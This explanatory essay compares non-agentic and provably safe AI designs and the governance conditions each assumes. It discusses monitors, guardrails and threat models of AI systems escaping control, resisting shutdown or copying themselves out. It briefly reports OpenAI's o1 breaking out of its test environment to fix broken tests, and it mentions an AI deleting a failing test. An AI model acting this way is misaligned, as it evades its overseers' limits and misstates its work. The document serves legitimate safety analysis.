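# What non-agentic and provably safe AI assume about governance

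## The proposed designs and the question they raise

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system pursuing aims its makers never intended. Most take the leading models as they are and try to improve their behaviour through further training, testing and monitoring. A smaller group would rather change the basic design. Their best-known proposals are Scientist AI, cognitive emulation, Safeguarded AI and provably safe systems. The methods differ considerably, but each is an alternative to the way the large AI companies now build and release autonomous AI agents. This raises the question of what happens if the alternative works but other developers go on as before, which engineering alone cannot answer.

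### What makes an AI system agentic

Agentic AI plans and acts by itself over many steps to reach goals. Suppose a company gives such a system access to its software and asks it to fix a security flaw. The system reads the code, writes a patch, runs the tests, rewrites the patch when a test fails, and installs the result on the live servers, without anyone approving the individual steps. With a non-agentic system, an engineer could describe the patch and ask how likely it is to break something. The system would return a probability, and the engineer would decide whether to install the patch and carry out the installation.

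Many systems fall between these two. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) split agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give examples in increasing order: a weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

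Bengio's group claims that an AI needs all three to escape human control dangerously, so removing any one of them removes most of the risk. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant and have strong wishes but be almost unable to act on them. The worry about systems with all three is that staying switched on and controlling more resources would help them reach almost any goal, so a capable agent would tend to resist shutdown and gather power even if its assigned goal were harmless.

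### Four designs

Scientist AI keeps intelligence high, limits affordances and aims to remove goal-directedness. Bengio and his co-authors proposed it in February 2025, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. The core of the current version, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05. Two features of the training should prevent the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, the developers relabel ordinary text as a record of who said what. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is recorded as something Ptolemy wrote, which is true. The Predictor has to infer the underlying facts from many such records instead of learning to talk like their authors. Second,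 training never rewards a prediction for what happens after the prediction is released. A Brazilian footballer could make the forecast "Brazil will lose" come true by throwing the game, and a predictor whose training depended on how the world turned out could similarly learn to make its own predictions come true.

A guardrail estimates the harm an answer might do before the system releases it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent. A second query gives a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, which is far too high, so the user receives no prediction. The same kind of check can screen another system's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch, while Scientist AI supervises the agent and forecasts the consequences.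 Work on the design continues in 2026. Fornasiere and colleagues report tests of each component at increasing scale, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply a formal safety argument. They list requirements for the relabelling step but don't give a finished algorithm, so a good part of Scientist AI is still a plan.

Cognitive emulation limits how intelligent a system is. Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed it in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. The company wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would reach their answers by steps a person can follow, whatever kind of code carried out each step. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone understanding why, and its engineers were to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where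 it was. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes many specialised models, each trained for a predictable task, with a human in the loop and no autonomous agents. The hope is that such systems would be safe because they are familiar. Laws and institutions already assume roughly human ability, and a system that stays within that range should fail in ways people recognise.

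Conjecture left most technical detail out of the first post because it did not want to contribute to the race among other developers, so the idea is hard to judge. The idea's standing in 2026 is doubtful. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, made cognitive emulation the last of five phases, after work on infrastructure, language design and scaling. Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture, was its chief executive until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

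*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan written for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), keeps the powerful model but puts a checkpoint, called a gatekeeper, between it and the world. One suggested test case is an electricity grid. AI models help human experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. Developers then train an AI controller to run the grid, and other models search for a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated limit. A proof-checking program examines the result, and only a controller with a valid proof may operate. Such a proof can cover an infinite family of starting conditions, which ordinary testing cannot do because it covers a finite list of questions. Dalrymple wanted the programme to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of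 pounds. ARIA has since launched the programme. The agency looks for research that could produce results in three to ten years, so 2026 is early to expect a finished gatekeeper.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already proposed something more sweeping in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their proposal starts from proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a written specification. Even if a proof is hard to find, checking it is mechanical and takes little computation, so the AI that wrote it does not need to be trustworthy. Computer chips would run only code that came with such a proof, and similar locks would control drones, chip factories and machines that synthesise DNA. The paper gives the example of a terrorist group that wants an AI-designed virus. The design software would not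 produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless, the data centre would not run uncertified design software, the synthesis machine would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off to spread the virus.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their paper a manifesto and invite readers to join the work. It is unclear whether anyone is pursuing the full scheme in 2026, but its main ideas became part of a wider programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, describes a family of designs with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. "Provably safe" here means that the verifier has shown that the system meets the specification, given the model, so the proof does not cover any hazard the model leaves out.

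The designs differ on whether to allow agents. Safeguarded AI allows them if they are proven safe. Tegmark and Omohundro do too, even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. Conjecture's design avoids autonomous agents. Scientist AI removes agency from the core system, but its developers accept that someone may build an agent around the Predictor, in separate code that people can inspect and with the guardrail on.

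### A safe system and a safe world

"This AI is safe" is a claim about a system. "No AI causes a catastrophe" is a claim about the world, and it covers every system that anyone runs. The formal argument for Scientist AI shows how far apart the two can be. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

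probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found at any level of fit to the training target, among all possible Predictors. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The authors expect *R* to be tiny, because a great harm would take many coordinated errors, and *C* to be modest, because nothing in the training rewards such errors. They argue for both expectations but have not yet measured either quantity. Even if both expectations hold, the result applies to only one Predictor. The authors exclude deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, agents built on top of it, and interactions among several Predictors. The theorem does not address other companies' systems.

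Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the gap, writing that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally. A reader who replied to *Cognitive Emulation* on the forum LessWrong made the same point as an objection. The reader argued that more human-like minds would not change the economic, social and political dynamics, and might only add brain-power to the forces driving the race.

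Each agenda is meant to reach an end state, a lasting situation in which the danger from advanced AI has passed. Until then the world is in the acute risk period, when one badly built or misused AI could cause a global catastrophe. Conjecture hoped to end that period before anyone deployed an AGI, by using human-level systems to speed up research on aligning stronger ones.

A technically successful design may still need governments, companies or markets to act before it leads to its end state. Such a requirement is a governance precondition. For Tegmark and Omohundro, one is that makers of powerful hardware build in the locks. These preconditions are hard to meet because of the safety tax, which is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up by choosing the safer design over the strongest one available. Conjecture granted that its own path to AGI was slower. It compared the two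 routes to the chess programs Deep Blue, which took a great deal of bespoke human work, and AlphaZero, which was far stronger and in some sense simpler.

Suppose a developer builds a perfect Scientist AI. It has no goals, it never deceives, and its probabilities are as good as the evidence allows. If five other developers keep running agents, what has that system solved?

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's agents have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With six developers running agents, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4 percent. If one of the six switches to the perfect Scientist AI, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent, a reduction of roughly a sixth. The risk does not fall at all if the developer that builds the Scientist AI never ran agents.

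That sum leaves out what the new system could do for everyone else. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues foresaw three uses: faster science, a guardrail on other people's agents, and safer research towards superintelligence. The guardrail lowers the risk from the other five only if they install it and accept its refusals, even when those delay them or lose them customers. The research helps if the five adopt its results, or if it produces defences that work without their cooperation. Either way, the results must come before one of their agents does the damage.

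## Conditions for success that the agendas state

A critic might suspect that the designers understate how much they depend on other developers, and that each agenda's success depends on a treaty, a regulator or a cooperative market that they don't mention. Readers can check this in the agendas' main documents, which are public.

An author can state a governance precondition, imply it by describing a plan that would fail without it, or leave it out. It also matters whether the author's definition of success includes the condition. A programme that aims only to produce a certified controller can succeed even if no company uses the controller, but one that also aims for a company to keep using it would then fail.

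### Scientist AI in 2025

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons why developers were racing to build superintelligent agents. Companies want profit, and the proposal cites an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has invested so far. Governments want military advantage. Some developers may also persuade themselves that the risks are small because the belief suits them. The proposal compares the race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union both risked nuclear war for strategic advantage. Bengio and colleagues add that competition favours more autonomous systems, which they consider the most dangerous.

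They conclude that "the only solution to such tragic 'games' is global coordination." They hope that if people could get many of the benefits of AI safely, countries might find it easier to agree on global regulations against the most acute risks.

The Scientist AI agenda states in strong terms that it depends on coordination between countries, which Scientist AI helps with but doesn't replace. A country that gives up agents today also gives up the medicines and discoveries they would have produced. With Scientist AI it would keep some of these, so it would give up less by joining an agreement. But a country that uses Scientist AI for research and agents for everything else may still do better than one that uses Scientist AI alone, which leaves a reward for breaking the agreement.

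The passage on coordination appears before the research plan, in a review of how people could lose control of AI. Under the plan, the system should explain and predict, have no goals, and become safer as it gets more computing power. These are all properties of the system, so the success criterion doesn't include global coordination. In the executive summary, the authors say only that they hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to invest in safer paths.

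Elsewhere the authors write that humanity must either choose not to build superintelligent agents or learn to make them safe before building them. Both options require every capable developer to wait, including those that doubt the danger. In case time runs short, the authors plan short-term and long-term work in parallel, so that some improved safeguard is ready whenever powerful AI arrives. This makes the research less dependent on a slow race but doesn't ensure that developers will use the results.

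Success also depends on preventing misuse. Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. A short program could run this loop. The authors want three protections against it: technical guardrails, security around the system, and law. Guardrails work only while the person running the system leaves them on, so only security and law can protect against a thief who copies the software or a developer who decides to remove the guardrails. The authors include this condition, with its need for legal support, in their summary of the research plan.

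### What the 2026 guarantee covers

The theorem that Bengio and colleagues published in June 2026 limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To define danger, the designers first write down a harmful event, *H*. In one of the authors' examples, *H* is that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server. The Predictor's risk score is the increase in the log-odds of *H*:

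ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)].

Here *p* is the probability of *H* if the system releases the answers its guardrail allows, and *q* is the probability of *H* if it never answers. A Predictor is dangerous if its score exceeds a limit the designers set.

The score measures only how much the Predictor adds to the risk. Suppose *H* is the catastrophe that the five developers' agents together have a 9.6 percent chance per year of causing. If the Predictor's answers make no difference to those agents, *p* and *q* are both 9.6 percent, so the score is zero and the Predictor counts as safe. This is a sensible way to judge one system's contribution, but every Scientist AI in the world could pass the test in a year when someone else's agent causes the catastrophe.

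The argument covers only the harms a Predictor might add that need many coordinated errors. The authors imagine a Predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, making 10,000 errors in all. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The authors say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example shows why they are confident. The reasoning doesn't apply to harms that need just one wrong answer, which the authors set aside.

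Some further limits affect what a government or a customer could conclude from the theorem:

- **Hazards missing from the data.** *p* and *q* are the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign on the training data, and they may differ from the true ones. If the data hold no sign of a hazard, the ideal reasoner misses it too, and the theorem doesn't count the omission against the Predictor.
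- **Risks that add up.** The guardrail judges answers one at a time. If each of a thousand answers raised the log-odds by 0.001, and the effects simply added up, the total would be 1, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7. The authors therefore also need to assume that even a perfectly honest Predictor stays within the overall limit. Whoever deploys the system would have to check this.
- **Honest mistakes and attacks.** The theorem leaves out errors that come from too little data or computing power. It also leaves out questions crafted to trick the system, and the possibility that someone rigs the training data or the starting assumptions.
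- **The choice of harm.** The designers pick both *H* and the limit. The authors call the choice of *H* a very difficult normative question and don't try to settle it.

The authors also admit that it is hard to confirm from the finished system alone that training never rewarded the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Tests can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but passing the tests doesn't prove the claim. If countries promised in an international agreement to build only Scientist AI, inspectors would therefore need to see how each one was trained, which developers guard closely.

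The authors set no condition on regulation, rival developers or adoption in their statement of scope, safety argument or conclusion. They mention competition in one clause, noting that competitive predictions depend on premises separate from the safety argument. They argue for accuracy in the limit of ample data and computing power, which does little to show how a Predictor would compare with a rival with the same resources.

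The 2026 paper leaves out the need for rules, which is reasonable in a mathematical paper and doesn't show that Bengio changed his mind about it. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science*, "Regulating advanced artificial agents". The 2026 paper cites that article, but for its account of why goal-directed systems are dangerous. Readers of the theorem alone would not learn that Bengio, its lead author, had described global coordination as the only solution to the race.

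LawZero's press release announcing the result, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), acknowledges the technical limits. It describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee, and it lists the main risks that the argument leaves out. But it does not mention regulation or competition between developers. This omission is harder to excuse in a press release, which is written for a wider public.

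LawZero also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is about predictions, and it doesn't establish that the safe design has no other drawbacks. A company deciding whether to replace its agents would also ask how much work the replacement can do without staff. The release also calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems and blocking their harmful actions. This implies that the companies running those systems must install the monitor and let it block them, a condition LawZero doesn't state.

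### Safeguarded AI

Of all these authors, Dalrymple went furthest in treating adoption as part of the problem. His 2024 thesis for ARIA has a section called "Aspirational theory of change", which starts from a worldwide scientific consensus on four points:

- Researchers can find a feasible path that uses frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
- Such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
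- Getting there would take less than 15 years.
- Along the way, the safer systems would yield more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

Dalrymple argued that if the competitors believed all this, they could rationally agree to take the safer path, using superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems until the acute risk period was over. He supported this claim with a simple payoff model.

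In this account, competitors have to change their beliefs about the cost and length of the safer path, but no government has to force them. Scientists can influence those beliefs, so the theory suits a research agency better than a plan that waits for a treaty. But a consensus wouldn't automatically lead to an agreement. Competitors could accept all four points and still distrust one another or disagree about who should pay, so "aspirational" is a fair description.

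Dalrymple also set up the programme's three technical areas to answer three doubts. The first was that nobody can write down what safety means in the real world, so ARIA would fund modelling tools that experts without mathematical training could use. The second was that a provably safe system would not be economically competitive, even with a good specification, so the programme aimed for a controller that beat uncertified alternatives in simulation on both performance and resilience. The third was that the economy would go on using mainstream AI. An organisation would have to keep a safeguarded system in real use to rebut this.

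His reason was that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The programme's success criterion therefore explicitly requires competitiveness and a first customer. After feedback on the first version, ARIA also brought its early work on applications forward so that customers' needs could shape the tools from the start.

Even full success would not show that the wider market would adopt provably safe AI. Dalrymple wanted applications in which people already hesitate to use AI because it is unreliable, such as running an electricity grid. These suit a first demonstration because a proof is most valuable to customers who can't tolerate failure, but for the same reason they test adoption where the safer product has its biggest advantage. A grid operator's purchase of a certified controller would be little evidence that a software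 company content with its current agents would switch.

The international conditions are more scattered. Dalrymple hoped for joint workshops, working groups and information-sharing that would reduce the incentive to race. ARIA looked particularly to countries exempt from ATAS, the UK's security vetting of foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, for collaboration during the programme. China, one of the two leading AI powers, is not exempt, so the search for a global consensus began without it.

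The thesis also has a passage on intellectual property, where Dalrymple explains why the modelling tools should be open-source. In the "ultimate vision", the tools would let developers check certificates from one another's systems and confirm that these comply with internationally agreed norms. International agreement is a large condition, and he does not say who would negotiate the norms.

By contrast, Dalrymple wanted a single, highly secure UK institution to do the machine-learning work, with a diverse board deciding what to publish, because the work could make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. The plan therefore also depended on that institution being governed well. ARIA changed the programme's course in 2025–26, so all this describes its original aims.

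### Guaranteed safe AI and provably safe systems

Dalrymple and colleagues also state that the wider programme they set out in 2024 depends on people implementing technical solutions globally. Immediately afterwards, they say they will concentrate on the technical side and refer readers elsewhere for the politics. They say this openly, but in only a few lines.

The definition of a guaranteed safe system also includes social conditions. It requires a specification that encodes the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. For example, the specification might limit how many accidents of a given size may happen per year. A verifier can only prove that a system stays within that limit, so the definition relies on some public process to set it and on people accepting the outcome.

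The authors expect some AI systems to become at least as critical as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, for which society demands rigorous certification. They think that, above a certain level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety before they may proceed. One of the worked examples, an AI that manages a data centre, assumes such rules exist. Part of its specification is to obey legal caps on computing power, which requires nothing of the AI unless a law sets those caps.

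In return, the authors expect guaranteed safe AI to make coordination easier. A regulator could examine the assumptions behind a proof and reject them. Rivals could check each other's certificates without trusting each other. The authors compare this to nuclear treaties. Countries ratified some of these treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

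The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a certificate shows that a particular system meets a particular specification, not that its owner has no other, uncertified system elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors have the same trouble with undeclared sites, although they can look for uranium. Certificates would help most if something else already stopped people from running uncertified AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro tried to supply that part a year earlier, with chips that run only proven code. Their plan includes the governance precondition as the last of its three steps, a worldwide standard for such hardware. They compare the standard to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a new drug. For AI, society would agree on the standards, and governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to enforce them automatically.

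They were also frank about the cost of their demands on governments. World output in 2023 was about 105 trillion dollars, and they asked whether human survival was worth spending 1 trillion or 50 trillion.

Their plan still depends on ordinary politics, though they doubted it would be enough. They saw little sign that the regulations then in preparation would withstand competitive pressure, and they wrote that normal political and corporate processes cannot stop malicious people from running open-source models on whatever hardware they can get. Locked hardware is supposed to solve this, because a chip that can't run unproven code doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. But governments would first have to pass and enforce a mandate to put the locks in chips, and companies that would lose business could lobby against it, as they do against other rules. The plan reduces how much governments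 must do only after the locks are in place.

Tegmark and Omohundro warn, in a list of research problems at the end of their paper, that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government. They ask for research on "provably compliant governance", meaning rules and incentives that would hold up against clever opponents, and describe this as an open problem.

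### Cognitive emulation

For Conjecture's 2023 proposal to work, its systems had to end the acute risk period before anyone deployed an AGI. Conjecture granted that its path was slower, so it could finish first only if faster developers stopped, failed or started late. The plan therefore implied a need for either some restraint on rivals or considerable luck.

Conjecture's secrecy about technical detail suggests the same, since it would make little sense if the company expected a safe design to spread on its own merits. Connor Leahy's later move to ControlAI is weak evidence about a research plan, but it fits the view that building the alternative would not be enough.

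### How far "quietly" is fair

The conditions compare as follows. "Inside" means that the condition is part of the authors' criterion for success.

| Agenda | Technical criterion | Outside condition | Where it is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, 2025 (Bengio and colleagues) | An AI that explains and predicts without goals of its own | Global coordination on agents; security and law against misuse | Stated, outside: coordination in the review of risks, misuse in the summary of the research plan |
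| Scientist AI, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | A low chance that training produces a Predictor that adds too much risk | None on regulation, rivals or adoption | Absent from the scope, safety argument and conclusion |
| Scientist AI as a monitor, 2026 (LawZero) | Honest estimates of whether another system's actions cause harm | Companies install the monitor and accept its refusals | Implied, outside |
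| Safeguarded AI, 2024 (Dalrymple) | A verified limit on the probability of harm | A competitive product with a real user; agreement among rivals | Product and user stated, inside, in the technical areas; agreement stated, outside, in the theory of change |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 (Dalrymple and colleagues) | A quantitative guarantee that a system meets its specification, given a model of the world | Global implementation; public decisions on acceptable risk | Implementation stated, outside, in the background; public decisions stated, inside, in the definition |
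| Provably safe systems, 2023 (Tegmark and Omohundro) | Code that carries a proof of safety | A global standard and a legal mandate for hardware; governments that companies have not captured | Standard and mandate stated, inside, in the plan; capture stated, outside, in the research problems |
| Cognitive emulation, 2023 (Conjecture) | Bounded systems whose reasoning people can follow | Success before anyone deploys an AGI, and so slower rivals | Timing stated, restraint on rivals implied; both outside |

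The word "quietly" is mostly unfair if it means that researchers hide their assumptions about governance. It is plainly wrong about Tegmark and Omohundro, who want a worldwide mandate, and about Dalrymple, who organised a research programme around the objection that nobody would use its results. It is also wrong about the 2025 case for Scientist AI, although the strongest sentence there is easy to miss in a quick read.

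The criticism applies more strongly to the 2026 material. The theorem can be defended on the grounds that it concerns only one component. That defense doesn't cover the press release, which recommends the system as a monitor for other companies' AI without mentioning that those companies would have to agree. The political condition was left out as the case for Scientist AI became more rigorous.

Most of these researchers state their outside conditions without arguing that anyone will meet them. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues number their technical requirements and describe experiments that could prove a key assumption wrong. The 2025 paper has only one sentence on the claim that safe benefits would make global regulation easier, and it begins with "The hope is". Tegmark and Omohundro explain how a proof-checking chip would work in far more detail than how governments would come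 to require one. Dalrymple is the exception, because he gave figures for how quickly the safer path must deliver and how much it must earn before rivals would choose it, so other people can check whether he was right.

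## The performance cost of AI that does not act on its own

Dalrymple thought rivals might agree to a safer path if it yielded more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI. Whether AI that cannot act would yield that much depends on the job.

Suppose the engineer with the security flaw asks a non-agentic system about a patch, and it estimates a 70 percent chance that the patch will work. The engineer tries the patch on a test machine, gets an error, and enters the error in a new question to get a new estimate. The work moves only as fast as the engineer does. The system also has only the information the engineer thought to include, whereas an agent that can't tell which of two functions contains the fault can run a test to find out. Developers can train an agent by giving it thousands of similar repairs and rewarding the attempts that work. Scientist AI's developers give up this way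 of improving its skill, because its training rules forbid rewarding a prediction for what happens after the prediction is released.

Cognitive emulation keeps a human in the loop, so it is also slowed by waiting for people. Safeguarded AI permits agents, but producing the proofs it requires takes extra work.

### Tools and services

The optimistic view of AI that only advises goes back at least to 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute, a prominent AI safety group, seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. He gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

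In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays the answer, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky expected AGI to work like this by default and to be "extraordinarily useful". If that is right, a tool is as intelligent as an agent, and its only disadvantage is the work of acting on its advice.

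The online post *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control, the best plan may be to let the AI run the project. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. The owner can refuse, but then has to settle for a worse plan.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, took a middle position in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each built for a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the range could keep growing without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. A service can take many actions within its task, so its users lose less performance than users of a pure tool.

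Drexler proposed services without dismissing concerns about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later remark in which he calls the importance of such concerns "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who can build well-behaved AI from tools could probably build a misaligned agent by the same methods. Good services may reduce demand for general agents, but people could still build them.

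### The price of approval

The best-known case against tool AIs is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argues that users and developers push to turn tools into agents because tools are less useful than agents and end up less intelligent.

The argument about usefulness starts with what customers want. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. Keeping a person in the loop also limits the speed of the whole process. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part used to take. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of trading.

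For an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a task has 200 steps. An agent takes one minute over each step, and a person who approves a step adds ten minutes. Working alone, the agent finishes in 200 minutes. If the person approves every step, the task takes 200 × 11 = 2,200 minutes. If only 5 percent of the steps need approval, it takes 200 + (10 × 10) = 300 minutes. In general,

slowdown = 1 + *f* × *h* / *a*,

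where *f* is the share of steps that need approval, *h* is the time an approval takes and *a* is the time the AI takes over a step. Full approval makes this task 11 times as long, and 5 percent approval makes it 1.5 times as long. The last column below shows the same task with an agent that works ten times as fast.

| Steps that need approval | Agent takes 1 minute a step | Agent takes 6 seconds a step |
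|---|---|---|
| None | 3 h 20 min | 20 min |
| 5 percent (10 steps) | 5 h | 2 h |
| All 200 | 36 h 40 min | 33 h 40 min |

Approval slows the faster agent by a larger factor. The slowdown factor rises from 1.5 to 6 when 5 percent of actions need approval, and from 11 to 101 when all of them do. So a company that accepts a small delay today may find the same rule much harder to accept with the next model, even though its reviewers work as quickly as before.

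Approving fewer steps also saves the reviewer time. Approving every step takes 2,000 minutes, which is more than four eight-hour days, while approving 5 percent of them takes 100 minutes. One reviewer could therefore handle about three such tasks at once during the slower agent's five-hour run, if their requests didn't overlap.

The 5 percent figure assumes that a person or program picks the right ten steps to check, because nobody looks at the other 190. It also assumes an AI that takes those 190 steps unattended, which is already an agent. The slowdown of 1.5 therefore applies to supervising an agent at a few critical points. Without an agent, the slowdown is closer to the bottom row of the table, and probably higher, since a person using a pure tool has to carry out each step as well as approve it.

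Human approval may also lose its value as AI improves. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

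The chess example shows that people eventually stop adding skill, but not that they stop being useful as a check on what the system is trying to do. Chess has a fixed aim that everyone agrees on. In other work, a reviewer who can't improve what an AI produces may still notice that it is doing the wrong job, such as deleting a failing test instead of repairing the code.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

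Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always match any tool by only answering questions, and it can do better where other actions help.

Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof also doesn't show how large the performance gap is. Real developers have limited budgets, and they usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Branwen calls this a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Today's language models get much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting.

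The stronger part of the case is a list of ways that making choices helps a system learn or compute. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to work on a problem, a training program can choose which examples to use next, and a system that interacts with the world can choose its own experiments.

A drug trial shows how much this can matter. Suppose a trial compares two drugs on 120 patients. Results for drug A vary widely, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and results for drug B have a standard deviation of only 1. The variance of the estimated difference between the drugs is

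25 / *n*ₐ + 1 / *n*ᵦ,

where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of patients on each drug. With 60 patients on each, the variance is about 0.43. With 100 on A and 20 on B, it is 0.30, or 31 percent lower for the same number of patients. Nobody knows the spreads in advance, so a trial that shifts patients as results arrive will tend to beat one with a fixed plan. Branwen puts the possible gain over even allocation at 50 percent or more.

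The gain comes from adapting the trial, which the AI doesn't have to do itself. A doctor could read a predictor's estimates every week and move the patients.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as agency. Branwen includes internal choices, such as where a network directs its attention. Bengio's group worries about systems that prefer some outcomes in the world to others, and its design, Scientist AI, allows many of those internal choices. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a mathematician sketches a proof, and another called the Predictor judges how likely each one is. The system may also use outside tools. Most of the choices Branwen lists therefore don't distinguish Scientist AI from an agent.

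Training on results is the main thing the design gives up. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues ban it so strictly that developers may not even choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how well each one did after release. Developers may record what happened and add it to the data for a later training run. The next Predictor can then learn that a certain patch failed, but nobody may select that Predictor for making patches succeed.

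Nobody knows how much skill an AI loses if it isn't allowed to act on its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If persistence and competence come from the same training, a developer can't remove the persistence without losing some of the competence. The o1 example shows that the two can appear together, but it leaves open whether an AI that only makes predictions could have found the same way to fix the tests.

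### What agents have achieved

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 leaves little doubt that agents are useful. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, a set of slides by Bengio from October 2025, cites METR's finding that this length had doubled every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. Over two years, the length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. Bengio extrapolated the curve to human level within five years. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

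Agents also do research. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud agent that worked on 107 research problems from recent publications. It beat the best human result on 86 of them, and the average relative gain was 25.2 percent. The team reran the agent's code to confirm the numbers it reported.

None of this shows how much agency improves performance, because the underlying models improved over the same period. A model that is better at software writes better patches whether it installs them or hands them to an engineer. The Google agent competed against published human results, but the people who produced them had no equally strong predictor to consult.

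A fair test would give two copies of one model the same computing power. Developers would train one copy on the results of its actions and let it work alone. They would train the other only to predict, and give it to skilled people doing the same jobs. The difference in time, cost and quality would measure the performance lost by removing agency. Nobody can run this test at the scale of the leading models yet, because no non-agentic system of that size exists.

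### Designing experiments without an agent

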